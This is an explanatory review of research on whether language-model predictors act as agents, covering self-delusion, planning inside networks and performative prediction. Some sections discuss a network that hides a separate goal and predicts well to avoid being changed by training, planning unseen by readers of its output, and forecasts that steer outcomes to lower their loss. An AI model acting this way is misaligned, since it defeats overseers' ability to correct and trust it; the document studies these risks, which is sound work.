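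Ortega and colleagues found that the delusion disappears if the system treats its own actions as interventions and updates only on what happens afterwards. This requires knowing which variables cause which, and a record of actions and outcomes doesn't always show that. The problem also shrinks when the context already contains the missing fact. For example, a booking model that can read the seat map doesn't have to infer from its own sentences whether a seat is free. Requesting an outcome can cause another delusion, because choosing a goal is also an action. A predictor asked to continue the record of a profitable trade will write as if the market were already in a state that made the trade profitable.

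To fix this without needing the causal structure, Douglas and colleagues propose letting the model act, recording what happens, and training it further on those records. In the new data, half of the purchases lose money, so the model learns that buying is profitable half the time. It still can't predict the price, and it will trade no better than before. The training only stops it from expecting to profit, which helps if it can do something about its ignorance, such as looking for more information.

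### Three cards

The second failure, which Douglas and colleagues call predictor-policy incoherence, can occur even when nothing about the world is hidden. The model evaluates a move based on how the people in its data would have continued the game, even though the model itself will make the later moves.

Their example is a game in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Choosing three diamonds always wins. Choosing a heart first wins half the time, whatever the player does later. Choosing a diamond first and a heart later always loses.

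Suppose that all the players in the training data choose at random. After a first diamond, a player wins only by choosing two more, so the chance of success is $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$. After a first heart it is $\tfrac12$. Asking the model for a winning game means conditioning on success, and by Bayes' rule

$$P(\text{diamond} \mid \text{win}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac14}{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac14 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12} = \frac13.$$

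The model opens with a heart two times out of three, although playing only diamonds guarantees a win. This frequency accurately describes the winners in the data, most of whom began with a heart, but it is a poor guide to how the model should play. After a first diamond, the model will always choose diamonds for the other two moves if it is still conditioning on a win. If the calculation had used the model's own later play, a first diamond would have had a success rate of 1, and the model would have chosen it with probability $\tfrac23$.

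That still isn't 1, because conditioning reweights the moves by how often they succeed instead of selecting the best one. Repeating the process moves the figure towards 1. For example, of 1,600 random players, 800 open with a diamond and 200 of them win, while 800 open with a heart and 400 of them win. A new model is trained on the 600 winning games and plays 600 games of its own. The 200 games that open with a diamond are all wins, because every winning diamond game in the data continued with two more diamonds. Of the 400 that open with a heart, 200 are wins. Each further round keeps all the diamond games and half of the heart games.

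| Training | Share opening with a diamond | Overall chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| First round of winners | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Second | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Third | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Fourth | 4/5 | 9/10 |
| Fifth | 8/9 | 17/18 |

In the first round, the share of diamonds falls even though the chance of winning nearly doubles, so a developer who looked only at the win rate would miss the problem.

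The card game also depends on luck, since a first heart sometimes wins by chance. If the moves fully determined the outcome, every winning game in the data would contain only moves that lead to a win, and conditioning on success once would be enough. This is why the Decision Transformer could find shortest routes from random walks, where only a short route can earn a high return.

Douglas and colleagues proved that retraining on successes works in general, under certain assumptions. The game must have finitely many states and actions, a fixed starting state and a fixed limit on the number of moves. The reward is 0 or 1, and its probability depends only on the final state and action. The policy sees the whole current state, and at the start it gives every action in every state some probability. Write $\pi_0$ for this starting policy, $R = 1$ for success, and

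$$\pi_k(a \mid s) = p_{\pi_{k-1}}(a \mid s, R = 1)$$

for the policy after $k$ rounds. Then there is an optimal policy $\pi^*$ such that

$$\lim_{k \to \infty} D_{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_k) = 0.$$

$D_{KL}$, the KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when they are the same.

The proof is easiest to follow for a game with a single move. Each round multiplies an action's probability by its chance of success, so after $k$ rounds

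$$\pi_k(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, P(R = 1 \mid a)^k.$$

If one action succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%, each round multiplies the odds in favour of the better one by 1.2, so the odds grow about 95-fold after 25 rounds. In longer games, the final moves improve first. The success rates of earlier moves then come to reflect good play later in the game, so those moves improve in turn.

The theorem assumes exact probabilities, which would require unlimited games. Real training uses a finite sample, so if the only sure win is a sequence of a hundred moves that the starting model almost never produces, it won't be among the successes and the model can't learn it. Within its assumptions, though, the result matters a lot for whether predictors resist agency. Each round is ordinary prediction of recorded games, yet the limit is a policy that maximises the chance of success. The argument that predictors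 aren't agents assumed that someone else had already written the text. Here the model produces the text and is trained only on what passes a filter, which is enough to turn imitation into optimisation. Reinforcement learning on outcomes has much the same structure.

### Padlocks and noughts and crosses

Douglas and colleagues tested both failures on small transformers. For delusion, they used a padlock game in which the player can flip one of 15 switches each turn. Ten switch positions in the code were the same in every game, and the other five were random. The experts in the training data knew the whole code, but the model could learn only the fixed part. Experts who had flipped the last switches had always opened the lock, so the model predicted success after its own flips too.

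The delusion measure was the KL divergence between the model's predictions of whether the lock would open and the true probabilities. It began at 1.3863, the score a model would get if it were certain of success when the true chance was one in four. After the model trained further on its own games, with the failures labelled as failures, the measure fell to 0.1773, but the share of locks the model opened barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%. A network trained only on random play opened 0.05%.

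Those figures may be what guessing would produce. Flipping five switches one after another tries at most six of their 32 combinations, or about 19%, and both versions opened roughly that share of the locks. Retraining made the model's predictions much more accurate but did not make it much better at opening padlocks.

To study incoherence, Douglas and colleagues trained a network with 2.68 million parameters on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, then tested it against an opponent who moved at random. A win counted as 1 and a draw as a half. Playing first, the model scored 0.5725 when the prompt didn't specify a result and 0.7125 when it specified a win. They then had the model play 10,000 games with a win specified, trained it on those games, and repeated the process. After two rounds it scored 0.8325.

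Without being asked to win, the retrained model scored 0.7675 when playing first, higher than the original model scored when asked. The training had moved some of the pursuit of winning from the prompt into the weights, but only for games where the model moved first, as it always did in the new data. When it played second without a request to win, its score fell slightly, from 0.3325 to 0.3175.

The results support the theory's prediction about play better than its account of incoherence. Douglas and colleagues also measured the divergence between the model's moves when it was asked to win and its moves when it wasn't. For the first player, the divergence fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees zero divergence only in the limit, but two rounds weren't enough to show a downward trend.

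Games this small are useful because the right answers are known. They show that both failures can happen and that retraining can help, but not how much of a large language model's bad behaviour comes from either failure. The padlock game was designed to hide the fact that mattered, whereas a real document often contains clues to what its author knew and how skilled they were. A prompt can narrow the possibilities further, as in the Professor Smith example. Douglas and colleagues expect the failures to persist in large models where no prompt can pick out competent agents, or where competent agents relied on information that the model can't get. A larger model wouldn't help in those cases, because it would only learn the same misleading pattern more precisely.

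They also suggest that developers might keep the failures on purpose, by choosing training data that leaves a powerful model mistaken about what it can influence or do. This safeguard would be fragile, because ordinary further training on the model's own results tends to remove it, and developers have strong commercial reasons to do that training.

### Language models and their own mistakes

Experiments on full language models have since found behaviour that resembles these failures, without testing the theory directly. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied models partway through reasoning about their next move on a grid. At 240 such points, the experimenters inserted a sentence claiming that another look at the grid showed a different move to be correct. This shifted the models' choices, and comparison with a neutral sentence indicated that the shift was mainly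 due to the claim's content rather than the added text. The effect was weaker later in the reasoning. This is close to a delusion, because a sentence reporting an observation influenced the choice partly as a real observation would. But the experimenters wrote the sentence, and the models could have checked the grid, whereas the stock-trader example has nothing to check.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models a task that needed no planning. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned numbers to a set of common words. On each turn the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even Qwen3-32B, the best performer in this test, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its attempts.

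To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers in the conversation with answers containing a chosen proportion of errors. They scored each new answer only on whether the model had added correctly to the previous total, so an earlier error didn't make later answers count as wrong. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did on turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters remained almost perfectly accurate after a long history of correct answers, but they too got worse when the history contained mistakes.

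This makes sense for a predictor. A page of sums with many mistakes probably comes from a careless author, who will probably make more. The model treats its own output as evidence about what kind of author is writing, and then behaves like that author. Sinha and colleagues describe this as a drift toward a personality that makes errors. How serious the problem is depends on how difficult each step is. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a counter that only required the model to add one held up where the running total had failed.

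Qwen3's developers used reinforcement learning to train its "thinking" mode, in which the models reason at length before answering. With thinking switched on, the models didn't show the effect, and their accuracy stayed level even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have made the models less inclined to continue the text and more focused on getting the task right, which would fit the theory of Douglas and colleagues. Alternatively, the reason may be that the models' earlier reasoning is absent from the conversation by the next turn and their new reasoning doesn't refer back to the old answers. The second explanation is hard to dismiss, because removing the earlier turns also reduced the problem in models without a thinking mode.

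## Planning inside the network as an aid to prediction

A model that writes one token at a time may still plan several words ahead. Next-token training can produce this planning even though it scores each prediction only against the next token. A transformer reuses its earlier computations when it predicts later tokens, so training also improves those computations for their later use.

### How a later loss trains an earlier step

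At every position in the text, a transformer computes a stack of intermediate results called hidden states. At position 40, a mechanism called attention lets it use the hidden states from positions 1 to 39. The computation at position 12 therefore both predicts token 13 and supplies information for every later prediction.

Gradient descent adjusts the network for both uses. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, show this by treating each position $i$ as if it had its own copy of the weights, $\theta_i$, although all the copies are really the same. If $\ell_j$ is the expected loss at position $j$, the direction in which training moves the weights depends on

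$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j .$$

The terms with $j = i$ train a position to predict its own next token, and the terms with $j > i$ train it to help with predictions at later positions. A passage of 64 tokens has 64 terms of the first kind and 2,016 of the second, though the terms of the second kind may be much smaller in size.

Such planning is consistent with the argument that next-token training does not reward a network for the consequences of the tokens it chooses. The gradient from a later token's loss reaches earlier positions only through the hidden states, so training rewards a network for preparing to predict token 40, but never for choosing a token 13 that would make token 40 easier to predict.

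Even the loss at a single position can require some looking ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word is probably "an", because the word after that is probably "accountant". In general, the correct probability of a token is a sum over everything that could follow it:

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_{x_{t+1}, \dots, x_T} p(x_t, x_{t+1}, \dots, x_T \mid x_{<t}).$$

*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Blondel and colleagues that makes a similar connection, and concludes that next-token training in effect trains a model to plan whole sequences. That conclusion holds for a perfect predictor, but a real network only approximates the sum, and may do so with a simple rule such as raising the probability of "an" whenever the text mentions finance.

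### Preparing for later, or just leaving traces

Wu and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a hidden state might help predict later tokens. In pre-caching, the network computes information for later predictions that is no use for the current one. In the alternative, breadcrumbs, the features that best predict the next token also happen to help with later ones.

To tell these apart, they trained networks with all the $j > i$ terms removed. Such a "myopic" network can still read its earlier hidden states, but the later losses no longer shape them. If it predicts much worse than an ordinary network, pre-caching must have been helping the ordinary network predict.

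They first built a task that called for pre-caching. At each position the network received a random number $x_n$ and a coin flip that came up heads with probability $p$. On tails the right answer was $x_n$. On heads it was the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten positions. A small two-layer network has trouble computing ten sines at once, but it can compute one at each position and add them up when they're needed. With $p = 0.01$, about 90% of the sines are never needed. The ordinary network computed them anyway. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for always answering zero.

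The difference was much smaller on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the design of the early language model GPT-2 on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens. The ordinary network reached a loss of 3.28 nats per token and the myopic one 3.40. A third network, which couldn't read any earlier hidden states, had a loss of 5.33. The myopic network therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context, so breadcrumbs explain most of what a model this small does.

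The gap grew with size among the Pythia language models, which were tested at up to 2.8 billion parameters. These runs started from models that had already had ordinary training, so the gap may have grown partly because larger models had more pre-caching to unlearn. All of these networks learned only by prediction.

### Rhymes at the end of the line

Much of the evidence for longer plans comes from rhyming couplets, where a writer has to think about the last word before reaching it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had trained a second network to split the model's internal activity into features, components that each respond to one recognisable idea.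 At the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the middle of the line as well as the end.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which re-examines the result on open models, reports the original study's figures for a random sample of 25 poems. Injecting a feature for a chosen word made the line end in that word 70% of the time. But the original researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems, either because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. They also didn't document how strongly they injected the features.

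Haiku had been through post-training, so it can't show what prediction alone produces. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) help with this by studying 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, including both base models and versions tuned to follow instructions. To steer a model toward a rhyme, they averaged its hidden states at the ends of lines with that rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference at one position in a new poem. Google's Gemma2 9B normally followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered toward "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

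Maar and colleagues also deleted the first line and the final word of each couplet, then had the model fill in the final word again. Every model used the remaining words to recover the intended rhyme more often than expected by chance. Instruction-tuned models generally scored higher, but the base models planned too. Training on prediction is therefore enough to produce some planning, at least for rhymes.

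But a model can carry information about a rhyme without using it as a plan. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) fitted simple formulas, called probes, to hidden states at the line break. In the largest models of three families, the coming rhyme could be predicted with these probes. Ma and Rui then replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme. This produced the new rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Those two models instead used the last word of the first line when they had to produce a rhyme. Maar and colleagues could steer both the base and tuned versions of Gemma-3-27B at the line break, so its use of that position doesn't depend on post-training.

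Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter test. The model's internal representation of a planned word must cause it both to write that word later (forward planning) and to prepare the words before it (backward planning). They tested instruction-tuned Qwen-3 models on sentences like the one about the accountant. The smallest model always chose "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Switching off its "accountant" features made "an" less likely, and strengthening such features in sentences that a model got wrong made "an" more likely.

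Hanna and Ameisen's couplets gave a weaker result. Steering the larger models toward a new rhyme worked about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming accuracy of up to 60%. But the words the models wrote on the way to the new rhyme didn't make it any easier to reach than the original words did. This seems to conflict with the results of Maar and colleagues, but the tests are different. Maar and colleagues tested whether the earlier words favoured the rhyme at all, whereas Hanna and Ameisen compared two sets of earlier words while still steering the model toward the rhyme, which could hide a small effect.

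Hanna and Ameisen suggest why prediction may produce so little backward planning. If a model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies the word anyway, which makes "accountant" easy to predict. When reinforcement learning trains a model on its own writing, a wrong "a" stays in the text and the model has to continue from it. Training on reward may therefore encourage planning more than training on prediction does. The higher scores of instruction-tuned models fit this idea, but instruction tuning often includes imitation as well as reward, so the scores don't test it directly.

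### How far ahead

Models appear to plan less far ahead outside poetry. On ordinary text, the probes Ma and Rui fitted to predict the token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

How far ahead a model plans depends heavily on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) examined small models trained only by prediction, some predicting one token at a time and some several. On strings from an artificial grammar, their hidden states held information mainly about the next few tokens. On a path-finding task, the hidden states of both kinds of model also held a lot of information about later tokens. One-token training was therefore enough to produce a long horizon in this case, whereas Jozdien had expected training on several tokens to produce an optimiser.

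Models may look further ahead when they write stories, but the evidence is ambiguous. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four instruction-tuned models of 24 to 32 billion parameters write 2,000 stories, which they divided into 23,355 events. Probes could predict what kind of change an event would bring (in a character, in a relationship or in the outside world) better than base rates for at least four events ahead. But their clear advantage over predictors that used only the text extended just one event ahead. The information about later events may be no more than an attentive reader could guess from the text.

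*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found a similarly short planning range in written reasoning. Signs of the final answer tended to appear in the hidden states only near the end. If so, much of the planning happens in the written text rather than inside the network.

### Looking ahead in chess

Chess gives clearer evidence of look-ahead because the best line of play is known. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, which normally combines a neural network with a separate program that searches through possible moves. They removed the search program and examined the network alone, which reads a position once and gives each legal move a probability.

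The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version didn't. The network keeps a separate hidden state for each of the 64 squares, so they could disturb one square at a time by replacing its activity with activity from a slightly altered board. They focused on the square where a piece would land on the third move, after the player's first move and the opponent's reply. Disturbing that square lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the square altered on the board and the one where the first move lands, disturbing the most important other square lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. A probe also predicted the best third move 92% of the time.

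They found a component that carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting a single number in it to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work and found signs that the network considers positions up to seven moves ahead and several lines at once. But *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that habits learned in training can override the look-ahead.

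Both the puzzles and the network differ from ordinary prediction. Jenner and colleagues chose positions where look-ahead was likely, and don't claim that Leela uses it everywhere. Systems like Leela also learn by playing themselves. Their networks learn to predict the moves selected by a search program that optimises for winning, so the loss is predictive but the data come from an optimiser. Leela is therefore good evidence that a network can compress search into one pass, but weaker evidence about how often training on text would lead a network to do so.

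### Fitting a rule while reading

The networks that von Oswald and colleagues trained on number sequences had a different kind of internal optimisation. They learned only by prediction, and what they optimised was a small rule fitted to the sequence so far. It's possible to see why a transformer would be suited to this. Start with the rule $\Phi = 0$ and take one gradient step of size $\eta$ on the squared error over the items already seen. The new rule is

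$$\Phi_1 = \eta \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} s_{t'+1} s_{t'}^\top ,$$

and applying it to the current item gives the prediction

$$\Phi_1 s_t = \eta \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} s_{t'+1} \,(s_{t'}^\top s_t).$$

A simple form of attention computes a weighted sum of the items that followed earlier items, weighting each by how closely the earlier item matches the current one. Further layers can take further steps, so the network can improve its guess without changing its weights.

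The network fits a new rule to each sequence, and only the method for fitting rules persists after the sequence ends. Training favoured this method because no fixed rule would have predicted all of the sequences.

### When training favours a learned optimiser

Hubinger and colleagues made a general version of this argument in 2019. A training process can either tune a network's responses to each kind of case separately or build a search procedure that works out the responses as they're needed. They illustrated the choice with a simple model. Let $P$ be the total amount of optimisation that training can supply, $N$ the number of different kinds of case, and $x$ the part spent on building the search procedure. If $f(x)$ is how much the procedure then contributes in every case, training does best with

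$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[ \frac{P - x}{N} + f(x) \right].$$

Separate tuning is divided among all $N$ kinds of case, while the search procedure helps with every kind. Suppose $f(x) = \sqrt{x}$ and $P = 1{,}000$. The best $x$ is then $N^2/4$, so 25 units should go into search when there are ten kinds of case, and 900 when there are sixty. Beyond about 63 kinds, all 1,000 units should go into search.

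Next-token training fits this condition well because text is extremely varied. A single model has to predict chess games, proofs, recipes and complaint letters. But $N$ should count only cases where search helps. Search does little to help predict a timestamp or the spelling of a name, and a large share of text is like that. Many cases also share simpler regularities, such as grammar, which the network can learn once without search.

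The next condition is limited capacity, which favours a short procedure for generating responses over storing a response for every case. Language models train on far more text than they could memorise, so training favours compressing it. But the network also needs enough capacity to hold the procedure and enough steps to run it. A transformer's fixed depth probably limits it to shallow searches like Leela's, unless it continues the search in the text it writes.

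Search also has to be a compact way to predict the text, which it often is when the people who wrote the text were searching themselves. The rules of chess and a way to look ahead take far less space than a list of good moves, and a model of how people choose can predict many different people. Hubinger and colleagues noted that a preference for short programs favours search for this reason, while a preference for fast ones works against it. Search alone isn't enough to minimise log loss, though, because another part of the network has to estimate how often the players find the best move.

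Even where search would be best, a network can learn it only if gradient descent can reach it in small steps, most of which have to lower the loss. Hanna and Ameisen think planning is hard to learn because the network needs both a representation of the planned word and a way to prepare for it in each context. They expect models to learn it only after simpler improvements run out. The circuits they found support this, since choosing "a" or "an" and writing couplets relied on separate mechanisms rather than one general planner. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gives another example of local planning. While a model was writing a function to arrange digits into the largest number, a feature was already promoting "sort" before that word was due. Suppressing the feature made the model write a different solution.

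### Planning a sentence and wanting something

These plans help the model write the current text, and they change when the text does. Haiku's "rabbit" feature helped the line rhyme with "grab it", and when the researchers replaced the feature, the model wrote toward the new word. The experiments give no evidence of a lasting preference for rabbits. A preference about the world would have to persist when the subject changed. It would also sometimes have to make the model write a less likely continuation in order to affect what happened afterwards.

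The same distinction applies to larger plans. To predict a general's letters, a model may need to work out a real plan for taking a city, and to predict the defenders' letters it would need a plan for holding it.

Such planning makes harmful behaviour more feasible if the model gets a goal from elsewhere. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a model able to plan without writing its plan down could scheme without alerting anyone who reads its output. They saw little complex planning in Qwen-3, but the ability grew with model size up to 14 billion parameters, and the leading models of 2026 are far more capable.

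### An optimiser that passes as a predictor

In a harder case, a network might have an entirely different goal and predict well only because doing so serves that goal, for example because good predictions stop training from changing the network. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* lists this among the ways a generative model could go wrong, and calls such a network an optimiser "instrumentally acting as a generative model".

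The training loss can't rule this out, because it stays the same if the goal leaves the predictions unchanged. More test data of the same kind wouldn't help much either. If such a network predicted badly on one token in a billion, adding 5 nats to the loss each time, its average loss would rise by five billionths of a nat, which no one would notice. Any argument that such a network is unlikely has to be based on what kinds of networks training tends to produce.

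A network that predicts for the sake of another goal is more complex than a pure predictor, because it needs everything the predictor needs, plus the goal and some way of connecting it to prediction. If each extra bit of description makes a network half as likely to result from training, then a network with a goal that takes $k$ bits to describe and $c$ bits of machinery for pursuing it is $2^{-(c+k)}$ times as likely as the pure predictor.

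An objection is that there are a great many possible goals, and almost any of them could give a reason to predict well. But long descriptions outnumber short ones only as fast as their weights shrink. If the descriptions form a code in which none is the beginning of another, then

$$\sum_g 2^{-(c + k_g)} \le 2^{-c}.$$

The number of goals therefore can't settle the question, which depends on $c$. The value of $c$ could be small, or even negative, if general reasoning about how to achieve a goal replaced many separate prediction rules. But a plain predictor could use the same reasoning directly, so a large saving seems unlikely. The starting assumption is more doubtful, because nobody has shown that gradient descent follows description length closely enough for this calculation to be reliable.

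A network that had to work out at every token why it should predict well would also have less capacity left for predicting. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that preparing for later tokens, though useful, slightly worsened prediction of the next one. The loss fell from 3.28 to 3.26 when a separate network supplied the earlier hidden states, so that each step only had to predict its own next token. However, the reasoning might shrink to a habit that needs little computation, such as "predict unless a certain sign appears", and larger networks might have capacity to spare. A goal reduced to a dormant habit could then persist, especially if it shared weights with useful parts of the network.

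I think the training path is the best reason to doubt this route, though only relative to the other reasons. Pre-caching shows that training can make a network do computation that helps it predict later tokens, but only within one document. The gradient doesn't reward computation in one document for lowering the loss in another or for influencing the next weight update. Yet a network that predicts in order to protect its goal would have to aim at those later effects.

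*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* describes how a network could still become an optimiser. Suppose an early stretch of training text favours the word "bananas", and the network becomes an optimiser whose goal is to write about bananas. If it learned to plan further ahead before the text changed, it could work out that predicting other words well would keep training from changing its goal. The network would have to be simple enough to pick up such a crude goal and, very soon afterwards, capable enough to understand training. With ordinary mixed text, the error would probably show up long before then. But the example shows that you can't tell from a good final loss how a network reached it.

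As a safeguard, the post considers starting each larger model from a smaller one that people have reason to trust. The larger model might then stay close to a plain predictor. This would reduce performance if models of different sizes work best with different mechanisms. It would also achieve little if training produces much the same model from any starting point.

Looking inside the network could provide more direct evidence, but current methods mostly start from a particular word, such as "rabbit", and trace what caused it. A hidden goal may not correspond to a particular word. Hanna and Ameisen propose tracing back from a broader action instead, such as the model's decision to make a certain suggestion. Researchers would first have to find the pattern of internal activity that corresponds to that action.

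## Predictions that change what they predict

Next-token training doesn't reward influence when the text is finished before the model reads it. But many predictions people care about can affect the outcome they predict. If a trusted forecaster announces that a bank is about to fail, depositors may take their money out, and the bank may fail because of the announcement.

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* is about a forecasting machine whose builders want it only to be accurate. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* lists some of what goes wrong in the story. The machine's answers shape events ("If it says stocks will rise, they'll rise"), and it can become more accurate by making the world easier to predict. Whether a real predictor would learn to do this depends on how people train it.

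### Two ways to lower the loss

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the thing it predicts. One of their examples is a bank that expects an applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that appear once people act on the predictions of a model with settings $\theta$. The model's expected loss on those data is its performative risk:

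$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(Z; \theta).$$

In ordinary training, the data don't depend on $\theta$. Here $\theta$ appears twice, so a model can lower its loss either by predicting the data better or by changing the data. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), a review of the field, points out that a firm needs some power over the population to change the data.

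Perdomo and colleagues distinguish performatively stable models from performatively optimal ones. A model is stable if no other model would do better on the data that the stable model brings about, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A model is optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data that it brings about itself.

"Performative Prediction" proves that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond only mildly to changes in the model. Under these conditions, the stable and optimal models are close together. The loss of a large neural network isn't convex in its weights, so the theorem doesn't directly cover language models, but the distinction between stable and optimal models still applies to them.

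### A bank run

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a bank run. Readers see the forecast and decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces $q$, the true probability becomes $f(q)$. The following version of their example uses rounder, symmetrical numbers:

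$$f(q) = q - 1.5\,(q - 0.05)(q - 0.5)(q - 0.95).$$

Three announcements are self-consistent, meaning that $f(q) = q$. They are 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95. The expected log loss is

$$L(q) = -f(q) \ln q - (1 - f(q)) \ln (1 - q),$$

which comes to 0.199 nats at 0.05 and at 0.95, and to 0.693 at 0.5. All three forecasts are perfectly accurate, but a run that happens half the time is harder to predict than one that almost always or almost never happens. If we choose among the accurate forecasts by their loss, we will always choose an extreme one, and announcing it makes it true. The loss is the same whether the bank survives or collapses.

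A slightly false forecast does better still. If the AI announces 2%, the true probability is about 4% and the loss falls to 0.176. The forecast is too low by half, but it also calms the depositors, and the gain in predictability outweighs the error. Differentiating the loss separates the two effects:

$$\frac{dL}{dq} = \frac{q - f(q)}{q(1-q)} + f'(q) \ln \frac{1-q}{q}.$$

The first term pushes the forecast toward the truth and is zero when $q = f(q)$. The second pushes it toward whatever makes the outcome more certain. At $q = 0.05$ the first term is zero and the second is about 1.16, so lowering the forecast slightly still reduces the loss.

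Ordinary training on recorded outcomes uses only the first term. Suppose the newspaper publishes a forecast and later updates the model on the result. The update treats the result as fixed, so the gradient leaves out the forecast's effect on it. If the first announcement is 0.4, the true probability is then 0.37, so retraining moves the next announcement toward 0.37, and over repeated rounds the forecasts fall to 0.05. If the first announcement is 0.6, they rise to 0.95. The starting point determines which value the model settles at, and training doesn't compare the two.

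The difference matters when one extreme is easier to predict than the other. Changing 0.95 in the formula to 0.99 lowers the loss at that extreme to 0.056. Retraining from 0.4 still leads to 0.05, so the bank would probably survive, but a process that selected forecasts for low loss would announce a forecast close to 99% and cause the run.

Reinforcement learning can provide that selection. If the newspaper tries many announcements and reinforces those that score well, each score includes the announcement's effect on depositors, so the second term returns. For finished text, a suitable reward made the reinforcement learning update identical to the log-loss update, but only because the correct answer stayed the same whatever the model guessed.

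### Changing the scoring rule

Log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters who can't influence the outcome get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no strictly proper scoring rule guarantees this when forecasts do influence the outcome. For every such rule, there is some response $f$ with exactly one self-consistent forecast, but a different forecast scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the world responds, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent.

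To see how large the errors might be, they simulated 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes, in which the true probabilities depended linearly on the forecast. Under a quadratic scoring rule, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true distribution, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities. This is only a rough guide, because nobody knows how closely real audiences resemble random linear functions.

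For a yes-or-no question, a designer can make a scoring rule whose best-scoring forecast is as close to the truth as they like, if there is a known limit on how sharply the world responds to the forecast. But accuracy then matters exponentially more for some probabilities than for others, so a model trained on such a rule might predict well near two thirds and badly near one half. The rule would still favour one self-consistent forecast over another. With three or more outcomes, no rule can achieve this precision, and a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens.

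Holding the outcome's probabilities fixed while adjusting the forecast works better. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several procedures of this kind, including repeated gradient descent, lead to self-consistent forecasts under suitable conditions. The particular forecast they reach depends on arbitrary factors such as the starting point.

### When training reveals the incentive

It isn't always obvious whether a training procedure ignores the learner's influence on its data. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built small tests for this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive "present" if influencing the data would improve performance, and "revealed" if the learner would come to act on it with enough capacity and training. An incentive that is present but not revealed is "hidden". Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even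 when the loss stays the same.

In their first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for both is zero. However, if it guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first number stops varying on the next step and becomes easy to predict. Such a guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but lowers the error later. Learners trained with plain gradient descent almost never learned to guess above 0.5.

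Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often did make the sacrifice. Each learner still followed the gradient of its immediate error, but the outer process copied those whose earlier guesses had made the current number easy to predict.

In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past choice. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by one point in the next round. The agent is supposed to maximise only its score in the current round, so it should always defect. Population-based training often produced cooperation here too.

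Q-learning, a method that estimates the reward of each action, also failed in three of five runs without any outer process, with the agent cooperating 80–90% of the time. The agent usually repeats its last choice, so most of its cooperative moves follow cooperation and earn 0, while most of its defections follow defection and earn −0.5. The estimates therefore attribute part of the previous move's effect to the current move, even though the method has no term for future reward.

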